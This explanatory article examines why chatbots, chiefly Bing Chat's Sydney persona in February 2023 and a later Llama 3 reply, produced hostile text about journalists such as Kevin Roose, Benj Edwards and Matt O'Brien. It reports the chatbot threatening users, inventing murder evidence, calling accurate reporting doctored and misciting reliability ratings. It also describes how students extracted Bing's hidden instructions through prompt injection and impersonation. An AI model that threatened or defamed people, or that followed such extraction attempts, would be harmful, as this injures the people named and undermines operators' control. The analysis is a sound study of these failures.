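# Chatbots' hostility toward journalists who reported earlier chatbot misbehavior

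## How a chatbot comes to speak ill of a named person

Several chatbots have produced disparaging text about journalists who had earlier reported on a chatbot's misbehavior. The best-known target is Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the New York Times, who in February 2023 published a long conversation with "Sydney", the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing Chat. Over the next eighteen months, readers sent him unflattering remarks that other companies' chatbots had generated about him, and in August 2024 he described his attempts to change the chatbots' responses. "Hostile" here describes the wording of such remarks and implies nothing about feelings. It is hard to tell whether press coverage caused the hostility, because a chatbot's answer about a person draws on several sources and a screenshot shows only the answer.

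### The Sydney episode

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced a limited preview of a new Bing search engine with a chat feature. The feature combined web search with an OpenAI language model more powerful than ChatGPT, later identified as an early version of GPT-4. Early users soon got the chatbot to reveal the hidden instructions that Microsoft placed before every conversation, in which it was named Sydney. According to BGR, Microsoft confirmed that the instructions were real and that Sydney was an internal code name for an earlier chat experiment.

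Roose spent two hours with the chat feature on the evening of 14 February and described the conversation two days later in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). He first asked about the chatbot's name and rules. Then he brought up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people repress, and asked for an answer "as unfiltered as possible". The replies expressed wishes to be free of the rules, powerful and alive. About an hour in, the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared love for Roose and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. When he asked for help buying a rake, it briefly responded as an ordinary search assistant, then resumed its declarations. Roose acknowledged in the column that he had deliberately pushed the system beyond its usual uses.

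Microsoft had published an explanation, *The new Bing & Edge*, the night before the column ran, as GeekWire noted. The company said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about what it was answering, and that the chatbot sometimes matched the tone of a user's questions, producing a style the company had not intended. A second notice under the same heading limited chats to five turns per conversation and 50 a day, with a turn being one question and one reply. The cap took effect on Friday 17 February. By the following Tuesday Microsoft was raising it to six turns per conversation and 60 a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. In the same weeks Bing Chat also produced attacks on other reporters who covered it.

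Roose closed his column with two guesses at the cause. The model might have been drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or his own questions about dark fantasies might have made an unhinged reply likely. The first explanation concerns what the model learned in training and the second concerns what the user typed, and both kinds of explanation recur in every later case.

### What goes into an answer

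A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the model is given a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web, and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each error, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The result is a base model, which will continue any text plausibly but has no settled manner as an assistant. If many articles in the collection put a reporter's name close to words such as "manipulative", those words become more probable whenever the model continues a passage about that reporter, even though the weights contain no file on any individual. Text written after the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training collection more or less ends, cannot have this effect.

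There is decent evidence that a name alone can change a model's judgment. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested this by having models rate applicants' suitability for leadership from short profiles, some of which gave the applicant the exact name of a prominent public figure. When a profile had little detail, the famous name raised the rating by 0.22 points in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and by 0.28 points in Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Slightly altered names, and names that shared only the first name or the surname, made no reliable difference apart from one shift of 0.06, so the models seem to have been responding to the person more than to the sound of the name. An irrelevant sentence saying that the applicant had once met the public figure at an airport raised Luna's rating by 0.19 when the profile was thin and lowered it by 0.25 when the profile was detailed. The shifts were small and the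 famous name helped the applicant, but a model that can absorb a good reputation from its training text can presumably absorb a bad one.

If a chatbot's hostility toward a reporter comes from its weights, it should persist when the user turns search off. The base model should show it too if it came from pretraining, and models whose knowledge cutoffs precede the coverage that supposedly caused it should not. The cutoff comparison is the most informative of these tests, though it is more useful for ruling coverage out than for confirming it as the cause. If an older model is just as hostile, the coverage cannot be the whole explanation, but a newer model's hostility could come from anything published between the two cutoffs.

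A model can also produce a damaging claim about someone without having learned anything bad about them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the developers of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, tested for this before release with a two-stage prompt meant to draw out nonexistent lawsuits against private people. Results varied a great deal with the name and the language, and the model refused in the vast majority of cases. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side*, published at the time of the Sydney episode, gives a simpler explanation, that models learn from huge amounts of human writing on the open web, so their output can carry the full range of human moods. Because a model can direct spite at any name, a test of hostility toward a real reporter needs a comparison with an invented one, about whom no text exists.

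After pretraining, the developer post-trains the base model to make it an assistant with a set manner and limits. A year after Sydney, Roose named two of the techniques in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly, and constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written list of principles. He wrote that companies had used both to make their chatbots as predictable and unexciting as possible. This mostly reduces hostility toward named people, since a bland assistant will decline to insult anyone. But post-training could also increase it, for instance by making the model generally wary of people who try to make chatbots misbehave. Pretraining and post-training both change the weights, so switching search off cannot separate their effects, and only a comparison with the base model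 can. Hostility that appears in the base model and fades in the assistant came from pretraining, while hostility that appears only in the assistant came from post-training or from the instructions the assistant runs under. Most companies with leading chatbots keep their base models private, so outsiders can seldom make this comparison.

A chatbot's reply depends on its input as well as its weights. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company's account of how the system worked, the model received the user's prompt, the recent conversation, Microsoft's instructions and the top search results each time a user typed something. Any of these can introduce hostility into the reply.

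Search results reach a chatbot through retrieval, which fetches web pages for the model to read while it answers. Bing Chat depended on it heavily. Its hidden instructions, which Sean McGregor reprinted in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (2023) on the blog of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, dated the end of its internal knowledge to some point in 2021 and allowed up to three searches per turn to bring it up to date. If that date is right, Bing Chat could comment on an article from February 2023 only by finding the article, or something about it, on the web or in the conversation. A view that comes from search should disappear when search is off and change when the pages change, with no new training. It should also be traceable, since the chatbot lists the pages it used. But Microsoft conceded that Bing's summaries may include information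 that the sources do not contain, so an insult with a citation still has to be checked against the cited page.

Microsoft's "metaprompt" is what most of the industry calls a system prompt, text that the operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A system prompt can assign a persona, the character a model writes as. McGregor compares the process to improvised comedy, in which an actor accepts whatever premise a partner offers and builds on it. He writes that if the instructions had described Sydney as a one-armed German astronaut, the chatbot would have combined what it had learned about astronauts, Germans and people with one arm. The real instructions were to write positive, interesting and engaging replies. Roose then offered another premise by asking about a shadow self, and the chatbot built on that too.

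Personas can measurably shift a model's opinions. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), researchers prompted models to adopt particular moral values and then placed their answers on a political map. Care and fairness moved the answers toward the libertarian left, while authority and purity moved them toward the authoritarian right. The size of the shift varied with the value and the phrasing. The researchers caution against reading the coordinates as beliefs. If a persona causes hostile remarks, they should disappear when someone runs the same model with a plain system prompt. They should also depend more on the target's role than on who the target is. The Sydney character might be as rude about an invented reporter who had exposed a chatbot as about Roose, which could be tested by swapping the names.

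The remaining influence is the user's question. "Why do AI systems distrust this reporter?" assumes that they do, and a model that accepts the assumption will supply reasons. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions, asked alone, with a correct opinion attached, and with an incorrect one. Every model, large or small, was susceptible to the user's opinion. Those questions had objective answers, whereas a columnist's dishonesty or self-interest is a matter of opinion, so a model has even less basis for resisting the user's view. Earlier turns of the conversation also affect how a question reads, so a bland question is no longer neutral after an hour of talk about dark desires.

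If a chatbot is hostile to a person only because of how a question is worded, the hostility should disappear when the wording is neutral. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) offers a good example of neutral wording. The researchers asked 19 models to describe each of 3,991 political figures, with no further instructions and no hint that anyone would examine the tone. In a new conversation, they gave the same model its own description and had it rate, on a five-point scale, the moral assessment the text conveyed. They also checked descriptions against Wikipedia summaries to catch cases where a model had confused the person with someone else. They repeated all this in each of the six official United Nations languages that a model supported. This was a sensible precaution, because *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which the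 language of the prompt affected a model's political bias.

### Why one answer is weak evidence

All of this is harder to test because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A chatbot always selects the most likely output only when the operator turns off this random choice, although McGregor writes that it does so in every case. Each token becomes part of the text the model continues, so a chance word early on can tip the whole paragraph toward praise or abuse.

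Suppose a chatbot disparages a certain reporter in 2 answers out of 100. Someone who asks once has a 2% chance of seeing an insult, while someone who asks 100 times has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If a thousand people ask once each, around twenty will get an insult, and only they will have one to post.

Sampling does not make models' judgments arbitrary. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 34 models rate 12 invented personality profiles in three repeated runs for *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, and found strong stability from run to run. Open-ended prose about a real person can vary much more than ratings on a fixed scale. But a model can have a steady tendency even when its individual answers vary, and researchers can detect it by asking the same question many times and counting how often each kind of answer appears.

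### An invented test

Ines Tarrow is a fictional newspaper reporter who published a story in March about a chatbot that insulted its users. A researcher wants to know whether a different company's chatbot is hostile to her. The researcher asks it a neutral question, "Who is Ines Tarrow, the newspaper reporter?", and a leading one, "Why is Ines Tarrow so unfair to AI?" Each question is asked 50 times with search on and 50 times with search off, always in a new conversation. A colleague who cannot see the conditions marks each answer as disparaging or not. All the counts below are made up.

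| Wording | Disparaging answers, search on | Disparaging answers, search off |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 19 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Leading | 33 of 50 | 13 of 50 |

Under neutral wording, the share of disparaging answers falls from 38% to 4% when search is turned off. With 50 answers in each condition, that 34-point gap is uncertain by about 15 points either way, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the hostility comes from the web, and the researcher's next step is to read the pages the chatbot fetched. The leading question also increases hostility. With search off, it produces 13 disparaging answers, compared with 2 under neutral wording, because the model supplies its own grounds for the accusation in the question.

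The 2 disparaging answers that remain under neutral wording with search off are not evidence that the model's weights store even slight hostility toward the reporter. When the researcher asks the same question about a second invented reporter, who has never appeared in print, 1 answer in 50 is disparaging, a difference of only one answer.

If that cell had held 18 answers instead of 2, the researcher would suspect the weights or the system prompt, since turning off search changes neither. The researcher could then run the model through the developer interface without the company's system prompt. If the hostility persisted, the next step would be to test an older version with a knowledge cutoff before March. If that version disparaged Tarrow once in 50 tries, the most likely source would be text published since then, though the company will probably have changed its post-training between versions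 as well.

If the researcher had asked the neutral question only once with search on and once with search off, the chance of seeing an insult with search and none without would have been about 36%. About 60% of the time, both answers would have been harmless and the researcher would have seen no problem. Readers' screenshots, by contrast, make insults look more common than they are. The test produced 67 disparaging answers and 133 others, and people rarely post the others. Nearly half of the 67 came from the leading question with search on, which a screenshot cropped to the insult would not show.

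## Bing Chat on the reporters who covered it, February 2023

Bing Chat began disparaging the journalists who covered it within days of their articles. Much of that early coverage was about prompt injection, in which a user types instructions that a chatbot follows instead of its operator's. This works because a language model receives the operator's rules and the user's message as one run of text, with no firm barrier between them.

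The day after Bing Chat launched, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used prompt injection to extract its hidden instructions. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, then extracted them by claiming to be an OpenAI developer and asking for "the full Sydney document", as the software developer Simon Willison recounted in *Bing* (2023). Several people got nearly the same text by different methods, so the text was unlikely to be a hallucination. One instruction was to refuse any request for the rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Benj Edwards reported the leak for the technology site Ars Technica on 10 February.

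### Benj Edwards

Users then gave the chatbot Ars Technica's report about it directly. A Reddit user described the results, the site repeated the experiment, and on 14 February Edwards published a second article, whose headline reported that Bing Chat "loses its mind" when fed the first. When Tom's Hardware asked about the site's coverage a few days later, the chatbot called the article "a hoax" by someone who wanted to harm it or its service. The article was accurate, and Microsoft had confirmed that the leaked instructions were real.

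On 15 February the chatbot attacked Edwards personally in a conversation with Gareth Corfield of the Telegraph. Harrison Dupré quoted the replies at length in *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist*. The chatbot denied that it had revealed any secrets and falsely claimed that Edwards's screenshots and transcripts were "fake and doctored". It then said that Ars Technica had not published fake news and blamed only Edwards, calling him a hostile attacker, a liar, a fraud and "the culprit and the enemy". Its replies described the Ars Technica article's claims, so it evidently had access to the article or a summary of it.

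Harrison Dupré called Corfield's query fairly simple and wrote that the attack came without any prompting, but her article does not reproduce his questions. The chatbot's reply begins by explaining whom it is not accusing, as if Corfield had just asked about the accusation, so he had probably pressed the point over several turns. That would explain why the chatbot discussed Edwards, but not the wording it used. Edwards responded on Twitter the next day, in a post that Willison preserved, that giving "a superhuman liar" the authority of a trillion-dollar company was deeply unethical.

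### Matt O'Brien

Associated Press technology reporter Matt O'Brien talked to Bing Chat at length on the same Wednesday, 15 February. He asked about errors the AP had already reported, which according to The Jerusalem Post included falsely claiming that the Super Bowl had taken place days before it did. NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, a reprint of the AP story, reports that the chatbot complained about past news coverage, denied the errors and threatened to expose O'Brien for spreading falsehoods. When he asked it to explain itself, it compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. It also described him as short, with an ugly face and bad teeth.

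The chatbot could not see O'Brien, so it had no basis for its remarks about his looks, and nothing in the AP story suggests that the murder evidence existed. Allyn (2023) reports in *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired*, a story for NPR, that the insults began only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should pull the plug on the chatbot because so many of its answers were wrong.

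Neither account records whether the chatbot had looked up O'Brien's articles. Its complaint that the AP's reporting threatened its identity could have come from a page it had found or from O'Brien's questions, which made clear that a reporter was asking about its mistakes. So his case is weaker evidence than Edwards's that the chatbot found coverage through search.

### The Tom's Hardware interview

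The Tom's Hardware interview covers more reporters and publications than any other exchange from that month. It probably took place on 16 or 17 February, because the interviewer asked about Roose's column of the 16th and went far past the limit of five questions per conversation that Microsoft set from the 17th. The interviewer tried prompt injection only once, early on, and the chatbot refused.

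The interviewer asked who had harmed the chatbot and what it wanted to do about it. The chatbot proposed suing, or harming people who had harmed it first. When questioned further, it named Liu and von Hagen, first in an answer that disappeared before the interviewer could capture it and then in one that stayed on the screen. The interviewer asked what it would like to do to Liu, and it began writing something like "I'll make him regret it". That answer also vanished, so the wording comes from the interviewer's memory. On a second try, the chatbot replied that it was not allowed to harm anyone and that both students should apologize.

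The interviewer then asked why the chatbot considered Ars Technica unreliable. It cited a low reliability score from Ad Fontes Media, which rates news outlets for accuracy and bias, but linked to a page that rates Ars Technica as reliable. It made the same error about the New York Times after calling Roose's column "a hoax and a fabrication". The Times scored 42.47, and Ad Fontes considers anything above 40 good. The charge of fabrication was also false, since Roose had published the transcript of his conversation. When asked what it would do to him, the chatbot proposed reporting him to his editor for violating journalistic ethics and suing him. It also listed the Verge, the Hill, Yahoo Finance, Yahoo News and Microsoft-owned LinkedIn as having published false or misleading information about it.

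The conversation already contained the claim that Ars Technica was unreliable, so when the interviewer asked for a reason, the model wrote the kind people usually give, a rating with a citation. This explains the scores more simply than Tom's Hardware's suggestion that the chatbot lied about them to get revenge. The chatbot's answer about ZDNet supports this explanation. It acknowledged ZDNet's high credibility ratings but rejected the site anyway, because ZDNet had reported that the chatbot was vulnerable to prompt injection. The chatbot rejected one site with high scores and another with supposedly low ones, so the scores did not decide its verdicts. Much later in the conversation, it conceded that people had got around its instructions, which was the main point of the article it had called a hoax.

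### The search loop

A chatbot with a search engine can find its own press coverage and respond to it. Von Hagen's case shows this most clearly, because Willison reproduced von Hagen's question, the searches the chatbot ran and its full reply.

1. The chatbot misbehaves. In this case it gave von Hagen its confidential instructions.
2. Someone publishes the fact. Von Hagen posted the instructions on Twitter on 9 February, and news sites covered the leak.
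3. A user asks the chatbot about the person involved. On 14 February von Hagen gave his name and asked what it knew about him and what it honestly thought of him.
4. The chatbot searches. It ran one search for his name and one for "Bing Chat", and the results included his tweet about the instructions.
5. The model writes a reply that fits the results, the hidden instructions and the question. This reply listed his university, his 503 Twitter followers and the tweet. It then called him intelligent but a potential threat, told him that its rules mattered more than not harming him, and warned that it would report him to the authorities if he hacked it again.
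6. The user publishes the reply, and the next search can find that too.

Edwards's first article reported the leak, and his second reported how the chatbot responded to the first. Corfield's conversation came a day after the second article. His tweet about it and Harrison Dupré's article of 17 February added two more pages that a search could find. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) lists these items by date. The exchange from leak to attack took less than a week.

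Bing Chat did not need new training to turn hostile toward reporters who had covered it. The model's knowledge ended before Bing Chat existed, but its hidden instructions told it to search whenever results might help, regardless of what it already knew. A model learns from a conversation only if its developer later trains it on that conversation. LAist's *Microsoft's New AI Chatbot Has Been Saying Some 'Crazy And Unhinged Things'* describes such tools as learning from their own use, which might wrongly suggest that the chatbot was accumulating grudges.

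When the AP questioned the chatbot on Thursday 16 February, it replied that it did not recall talking to the AP or comparing anyone to Hitler, and that this sounded unlikely. The previous day's conversation was missing from the model's input, so its denial was not evidence about what it had said. Microsoft was updating the service daily and may have changed the model during that week, but the replies can be explained without such a change.

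Willison became a target the same way. A Twitter user gave Bing Chat a link to Willison's post and mentioned that it reported the chatbot's belief that the year was 2022. The chatbot searched for the link and replied that the post was fiction, that Willison had invented the conversation in it, and that he had used a fake date. Willison had taken the conversation from a Reddit user's screenshots, and the link contained the correct date, 15 February 2023. It is unclear how much of the post the model read, because the link and the user's message contained most of the information in the reply.

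Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, spent about two hours with the chatbot that week and found that after a search, its next reply was much more likely to drop the Sydney persona for the flat voice of an ordinary search assistant. The chatbot's reply to von Hagen has both voices, a plain summary of his biography followed by a threat. The pages it found can explain the summary and the chatbot's knowledge of the leak, but not the hostility of the threat.

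### Leading questions

Von Hagen's question is an obvious possible cause of the hostility. After asking for an honest opinion, he asked whether it was more important to protect the chatbot's rules from being "changed and manipulated by me" or to avoid harming him. The question presents him as a threat and offers harm as one of two options, and the chatbot chose that option.

Thompson first asked neutral questions. When he asked what the chatbot knew about von Hagen, it gave a short biography that mentioned the tweet about the rules. It said the tweet did not bother it because von Hagen had revealed nothing confidential. Asked whether von Hagen wanted to harm it, it called him friendly and intelligent. It had found the same event through search, but its answers were not hostile. Thompson got a threatening answer only after several more questions, when he told the chatbot to pretend that it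 was Sydney and that its rules did not apply, and to explain how it would take revenge. It wrote several paragraphs, which the software deleted before he could save them. Axios reported that Thompson had got Bing to vow revenge on a German student, but left out these steps.

His later questions about Liu were even more leading. In a new session, he asked the chatbot to imagine an AI that was its opposite and describe how that AI would teach Liu a lesson. The chatbot named the character Venom and said Venom might call Liu a bad hacker or a bad student with no friends, but added that this would be false. These insults are hard to count as the chatbot's opinion of Liu.

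Thompson's neutral test is useful evidence, but it was a single conversation. He also never reproduced other people's results by repeating their prompts, and he wondered whether Microsoft was changing the system. So the difference between the answers he and von Hagen received could be partly due to chance or an update. Nobody outside Microsoft appears to have repeated the question often enough to find out before the limits took effect.

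The other exchanges also involved leading questions. Tom's Hardware's opening question assumed that someone had harmed the chatbot, and O'Brien raised the idea of shutting it down. Like Microsoft, the writer Dan Sinker thought the chatbot reflected the user's tone. He wrote that in a long session it remembers little except the conversation, so it becomes testy if the user is testy.

The interviewer asked who had harmed the chatbot but gave no names, and Liu and von Hagen were unknown to the public in 2021. Unless the interviewer had mentioned them earlier, the model must have got their names from a search.

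The chatbot was also hostile to people who had received no press coverage. In an exchange that Willison reprinted, a Reddit user asked where the new Avatar film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and the film had not come out. When the user disagreed, it accused them of being rude and deceitful, told them they had not been a good user and demanded an apology. The persona was apparently hostile to anyone who contradicted it, including reporters who asked about its errors. Coverage mattered more for people who were not in the conversation, such as Edwards, whom the chatbot could attack only because a page or a user had brought him up.

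### The hidden instructions

Willison published the instructions in full. They run to several dozen lines, and the chatbot drew on them heavily in its reply to von Hagen. It told him that it could not reveal its rules, then listed several of them. It called the rules "confidential and permanent", a phrase from the instructions. It promised to handle harmful requests in the three ways the instructions prescribe, by adding a disclaimer, summarizing search results harmlessly or doing a similar but harmless task. It also mentioned the ban on creative content for influential politicians, which had nothing to do with his question.

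This helps explain why the replies focused so much on rules, manipulation and harm. The instructions warn about users who try to manipulate Sydney, and search results describing someone who had extracted the instructions would match that warning. The instructions may also explain the denials. A model told to keep its rules secret, then shown an article reporting that it had revealed them, might well write that the article was wrong. This is a plausible guess, but nobody could check it without running the model with and without those lines.

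Bing Chat's instructions do not explain the insults. They required positive, uncontroversial responses and barred the chatbot from adding anything to what the search results contained. The accusation that Edwards had doctored his screenshots broke both rules. Thompson also got mild answers about von Hagen from a chatbot that presumably had much the same instructions.

Willison offered two theories. The first was that Microsoft had relied on written instructions instead of the training from human feedback that its partner OpenAI used for ChatGPT, and that the instruction to be "entertaining and engaging" then produced the behavior. A lack of such training would fit the AP's observation that ChatGPT was far less likely to insult people. But Willison was guessing from outside the company, and Microsoft would not discuss how it had trained the model. His second theory was that the trouble came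 in long conversations, possibly when the instructions had dropped out of the text the model could still read.

That theory cannot be right for von Hagen, because the reply he received repeats the instructions, so the model could still read them. The reply also opens with a greeting that the instructions reserve for the start of a conversation, which suggests that the threat came in the chatbot's first answer. O'Brien's case also conflicts with Microsoft's version of the theory, which blamed sessions of 15 or more questions, because the AP found the chatbot defensive after only a handful.

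### What Microsoft changed

Bing Chat already had some safeguards. O'Brien, Thompson and the Tom's Hardware interviewer all saw it produce a hostile answer and then erase it. It then gave O'Brien a fun fact about the full name of Cap'n Crunch, the cereal mascot. Microsoft later described what was probably the mechanism. Classifiers flag harmful text in a user's prompt or the chatbot's response, and the system can then withhold the response or change the subject. In February these checks evidently acted too late to keep users from reading part of the answer.

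The limit of five turns per conversation addressed the changes in tone that could build up over a long session. Microsoft explained that users had to clear the context at the end of each session so that the model would not get confused. Company data showed that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so few people would notice the limit. The limit would have ended O'Brien's conversation and the Tom's Hardware interview early, but it would not have prevented the threat to von Hagen if that threat really did come in the first reply.

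Another change did more to interrupt the search loop. Willison found that by 17 February, Bing Chat met attempts to discuss its own AI with a stock reply that it preferred not to continue the conversation. Microsoft also rewrote the hidden instructions, telling the chatbot to end a conversation when it disagreed with the user and to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience. Its refusal to discuss itself made it harder to draw the chatbot into defending itself against an article, though a user could still ask about the author.

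These measures reduced the hostility but may not have ended it. On 21 February, Tech Newsday's *Bing chatbot threatens user* (2023) reported that Toby Ord, a research fellow at Oxford, had shared another exchange in which von Hagen introduced himself and asked for an honest assessment. This time the chatbot threatened to expose personal information that could ruin his reputation. The report does not date the conversation, so it may predate the limits.

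Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the bad cases were a handful among many thousands, and that a million people were testing the preview. That may be true of conversations overall, but few testers would have asked about a journalist who had covered the chatbot, and Microsoft published no figures for those who did. Within days Microsoft was loosening its chat limits. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that the company planned to allow 100 chats a day and stop counting ordinary searches toward the total. Microsoft then added a setting for "Precise", "Balanced" or "Creative" replies.

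## What later chatbots said about Kevin Roose

Chatbots continued to make hostile remarks about Roose after Microsoft restricted Bing Chat, and at least one of the remarks came from a model that Microsoft had nothing to do with. Roose described them in a New York Times column of 30 August 2024, *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?*, which is the source of nearly everything on the public record about them. The article-recommendation site Longreads reprinted the central passage. Baldur Bjarnason's *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end* and Harrison Dupré's *Shady Firms Say They’re Already Manipulating Chatbots to Say Nice Things* both discuss the column, but neither reports a hostile reply that Roose had not already reported.

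These accounts mention three groups of replies, with very little detail about any of them.

| Reply | Model | Question | System prompt | Search | Repeated by anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' screenshots, sent for months after February 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Roose's own queries, as Longreads summarizes them | Not stated | His name, or a request to look at his work | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
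| One user's exchange, 2024 | "A version of" Meta's Llama 3 | "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### The readers' screenshots

Roose wrote that in the screenshots the chatbots "seemed oddly hostile" whenever his name came up. The three accounts do not quote any of the screenshots or give their number, their dates, the companies whose chatbots produced them, or what the readers had typed beforehand. These readers presumably knew about Sydney, and some may have mentioned it in their questions, which would have given the chatbot material for a hostile answer.

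Roose's own queries are no better documented. Longreads' introduction to the passage mentions "some shade and even downright hostility" when he entered his name or asked a chatbot about his work, but this is an editor's summary with no example. Harrison Dupré wrote that a lot of chatbots already disliked Roose, but she named no chatbot and was describing the same column, so her claim goes further than her evidence.

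An earlier column by Roose gives some reason to think the hostility was uncommon, at least in the leading products. By February 2024 he had spent a year testing dozens of chatbots, hoping to find one with some of Sydney's edge, and had found nothing close. He complained that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini "talk like obsequious dorks" and that it was nearly impossible to get chatbots to take a position on sensitive subjects. The column was about whether chatbots had become too tame, so he had an obvious reason to mention any that regularly insulted him, but he mentioned none. He may have been saving the material, the insults may have been too mild to count, or they may have come from less restricted chatbots. He noted that open-source projects had produced some that users could push into offensive replies.

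### The Llama 3 reply

The Llama 3 exchange is the only case with a quoted question and answer. Roose described the answer as several bitter paragraphs ending with "I hate Kevin Roose." He pointed out that Llama 3 had no connection to Bing or Microsoft and came out more than a year after Sydney. If the model was running without search, the hostility must have come from its training or its prompt.

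The accounts don't show whether search was off, who the user was, or whether any conversation came before the question. Meta's own assistant, which ran on Llama 3, could search the web, but a copy of the model that a user runs independently can't unless someone adds search.

The question's wording made a hostile answer more likely. "How do you feel" invites an emotional answer, and "these days" implies that the chatbot had earlier feelings about Roose that may have changed. Sydney is the one with that history, so a model whose training text covered the episode could easily treat the question as addressed to Sydney and answer in that character. It is also easy to write a story in which Sydney's love for Roose turned to hatred after the column and Microsoft's restrictions, and people had already written parts of it. Harrison Dupré's retelling has the chatbot furious that Roose did not leave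 his wife, although in Roose's own account it kept returning to declarations of love.

The version of Llama 3 that wrote the reply also matters, because Meta released both base models and post-trained assistants. A post-trained assistant usually denies having feelings when asked about them. Several paragraphs of hatred are more typical of a base model, or of an assistant instructed to play a character.

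Some evidence from the same month fits the idea of a base model. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern noted in the summer of 2024 that people were reporting Sydney-like behavior from several newer models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The most striking samples came from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta had released. Gwern thought this unsurprising because Meta had scraped so much of the web that its data must have included a lot of text about Sydney, a model of that size memorizes efficiently, and no post-training had covered up the persona. Llama 3.1 was also recent enough for its training text to include the aftermath. Gwern did not mention Roose, and the samples came from people who were interested in Sydney and may have been trying to elicit it. The samples show that a Llama model could write as Sydney, which makes it plausible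 that the "I" in "I hate Kevin Roose" was Sydney's, but they do not identify the model in Roose's column.

Even if every setting were known, one reply would not show how often the model gave such answers. In August 2022, six months before the Sydney conversation, the data scientist Max Woolf asked an earlier Meta chatbot, BlenderBot 3, how it felt about Mark Zuckerberg as Facebook's chief executive. Harrison Dupré reported that the chatbot gave very different answers, one of which described Zuckerberg as a bad person. Anyone who had seen only that reply could have concluded that the chatbot hated him.

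The Llama 3 case is also the easiest to check. Microsoft's early version of Bing Chat is gone, and companies replace the models behind their chatbots without notice, but Meta published Llama 3's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can still ask each version the same question a few hundred times about Roose, then about another columnist. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Roose's theory

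Roose thought that companies had scraped many of the stories about his Sydney conversation and trained other AI systems on them. He thought those systems then learned to associate his name with "the demise of a prominent chatbot", and so, he wrote, "they saw me as a threat". He said his conversations with AI researchers, some of whom had worked on Bing, supported this theory. Longreads and Bjarnason both quote this passage, but neither names the researchers or reports anything they had observed. Those who worked on Bing could have known a lot about its training but not necessarily what Meta used for its own.

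The claim about scraping is plausible. Roose recalled in February 2024 that the column had led to nonstop news coverage, mentions in congressional hearings and a craft beer called Sydney Loves Kevin. He estimated that the transcript alone ran to about 10,000 words. A developer that collected news and social media posts after February 2023 would have had to make a special effort to leave all of this out.

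The link between his name and the chatbot's end is also plausible, because Roose and others made it in their writing. In the same column, he said that Microsoft had given Bing "a lobotomy" after his article and that other companies had then locked down their own chatbots.

The weak part of the theory is the step from association to hostility. A model can associate a reporter with the end of a product, or with a bank's collapse, without insulting the reporter. Much of the press treated the chatbot as the problem, which would make a model more likely to describe Roose neutrally or even favorably. Llama 3 also was not affected by what happened to Bing. To express hatred, the model would have to be writing as a character with a reason to resent Roose, or repeating people who took Sydney's side. Some people did, though some of them were joking. Gwern quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen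 posting "FREE SYDNEY" on 6 August 2024, a few weeks before Roose's column. If this is what happened, "saw me as a threat" is misleading, since the resentment would belong to a character or to the people who wrote the training text.

Roose also said he had heard that engineers at one technology company listed "don't break up Kevin Roose's marriage" as their top priority for a coming release. This is secondhand and may have been a joke. If it was true, at least one company had Roose in mind while shaping a chatbot's behavior, which could have affected the model even without news coverage in its training text. The effect would probably have been to make the chatbot careful with him.

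### Karpathy's comparison with Roko's basilisk

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, compared Roose's situation to a real-life version of Roko's basilisk. Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment, posted on the internet forum LessWrong in 2010, about a future superintelligent AI that would torture everyone who knew it might exist but did not help create it.

The two cases are similar in that the imagined AI punishes people for what they did before it existed, and Llama 3 did not exist when Roose wrote about Sydney. But in the thought experiment, the prospect of punishment is supposed to make people help build the AI, and the insults to Roose put no such pressure on anyone. Roose also described the basilisk loosely, as an AI that keeps track of its enemies and punishes them for eternity. In the original, the offense is failing to help build the AI, which is different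 from reporting on a chatbot's behavior.

The Longreads passage contains only Roose's paraphrase of Karpathy, followed by "(Gulp.)", so the two men may not have meant the comparison very seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, banned discussion of the basilisk thought experiment there for five years. According to Junkee, he later explained that he had never believed the theory and had reacted in anger because the post frightened some of the forum's users.

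### Bjarnason's objection

Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, rejected both the theory and the comparison. He argued that a language model is a statistical model of text from the internet and that treating it as a thinking entity is a category error. In his view, a model that generates a statement that it hates Roose is reproducing the most common response to his name on the internet, not judging what he did to other AIs. He said Roose was probably the kind of person one tries to avoid at parties. He accused Roose of inventing the idea that the chatbots were people who resented him for the loss of one of their own, to avoid asking why the internet disliked him.

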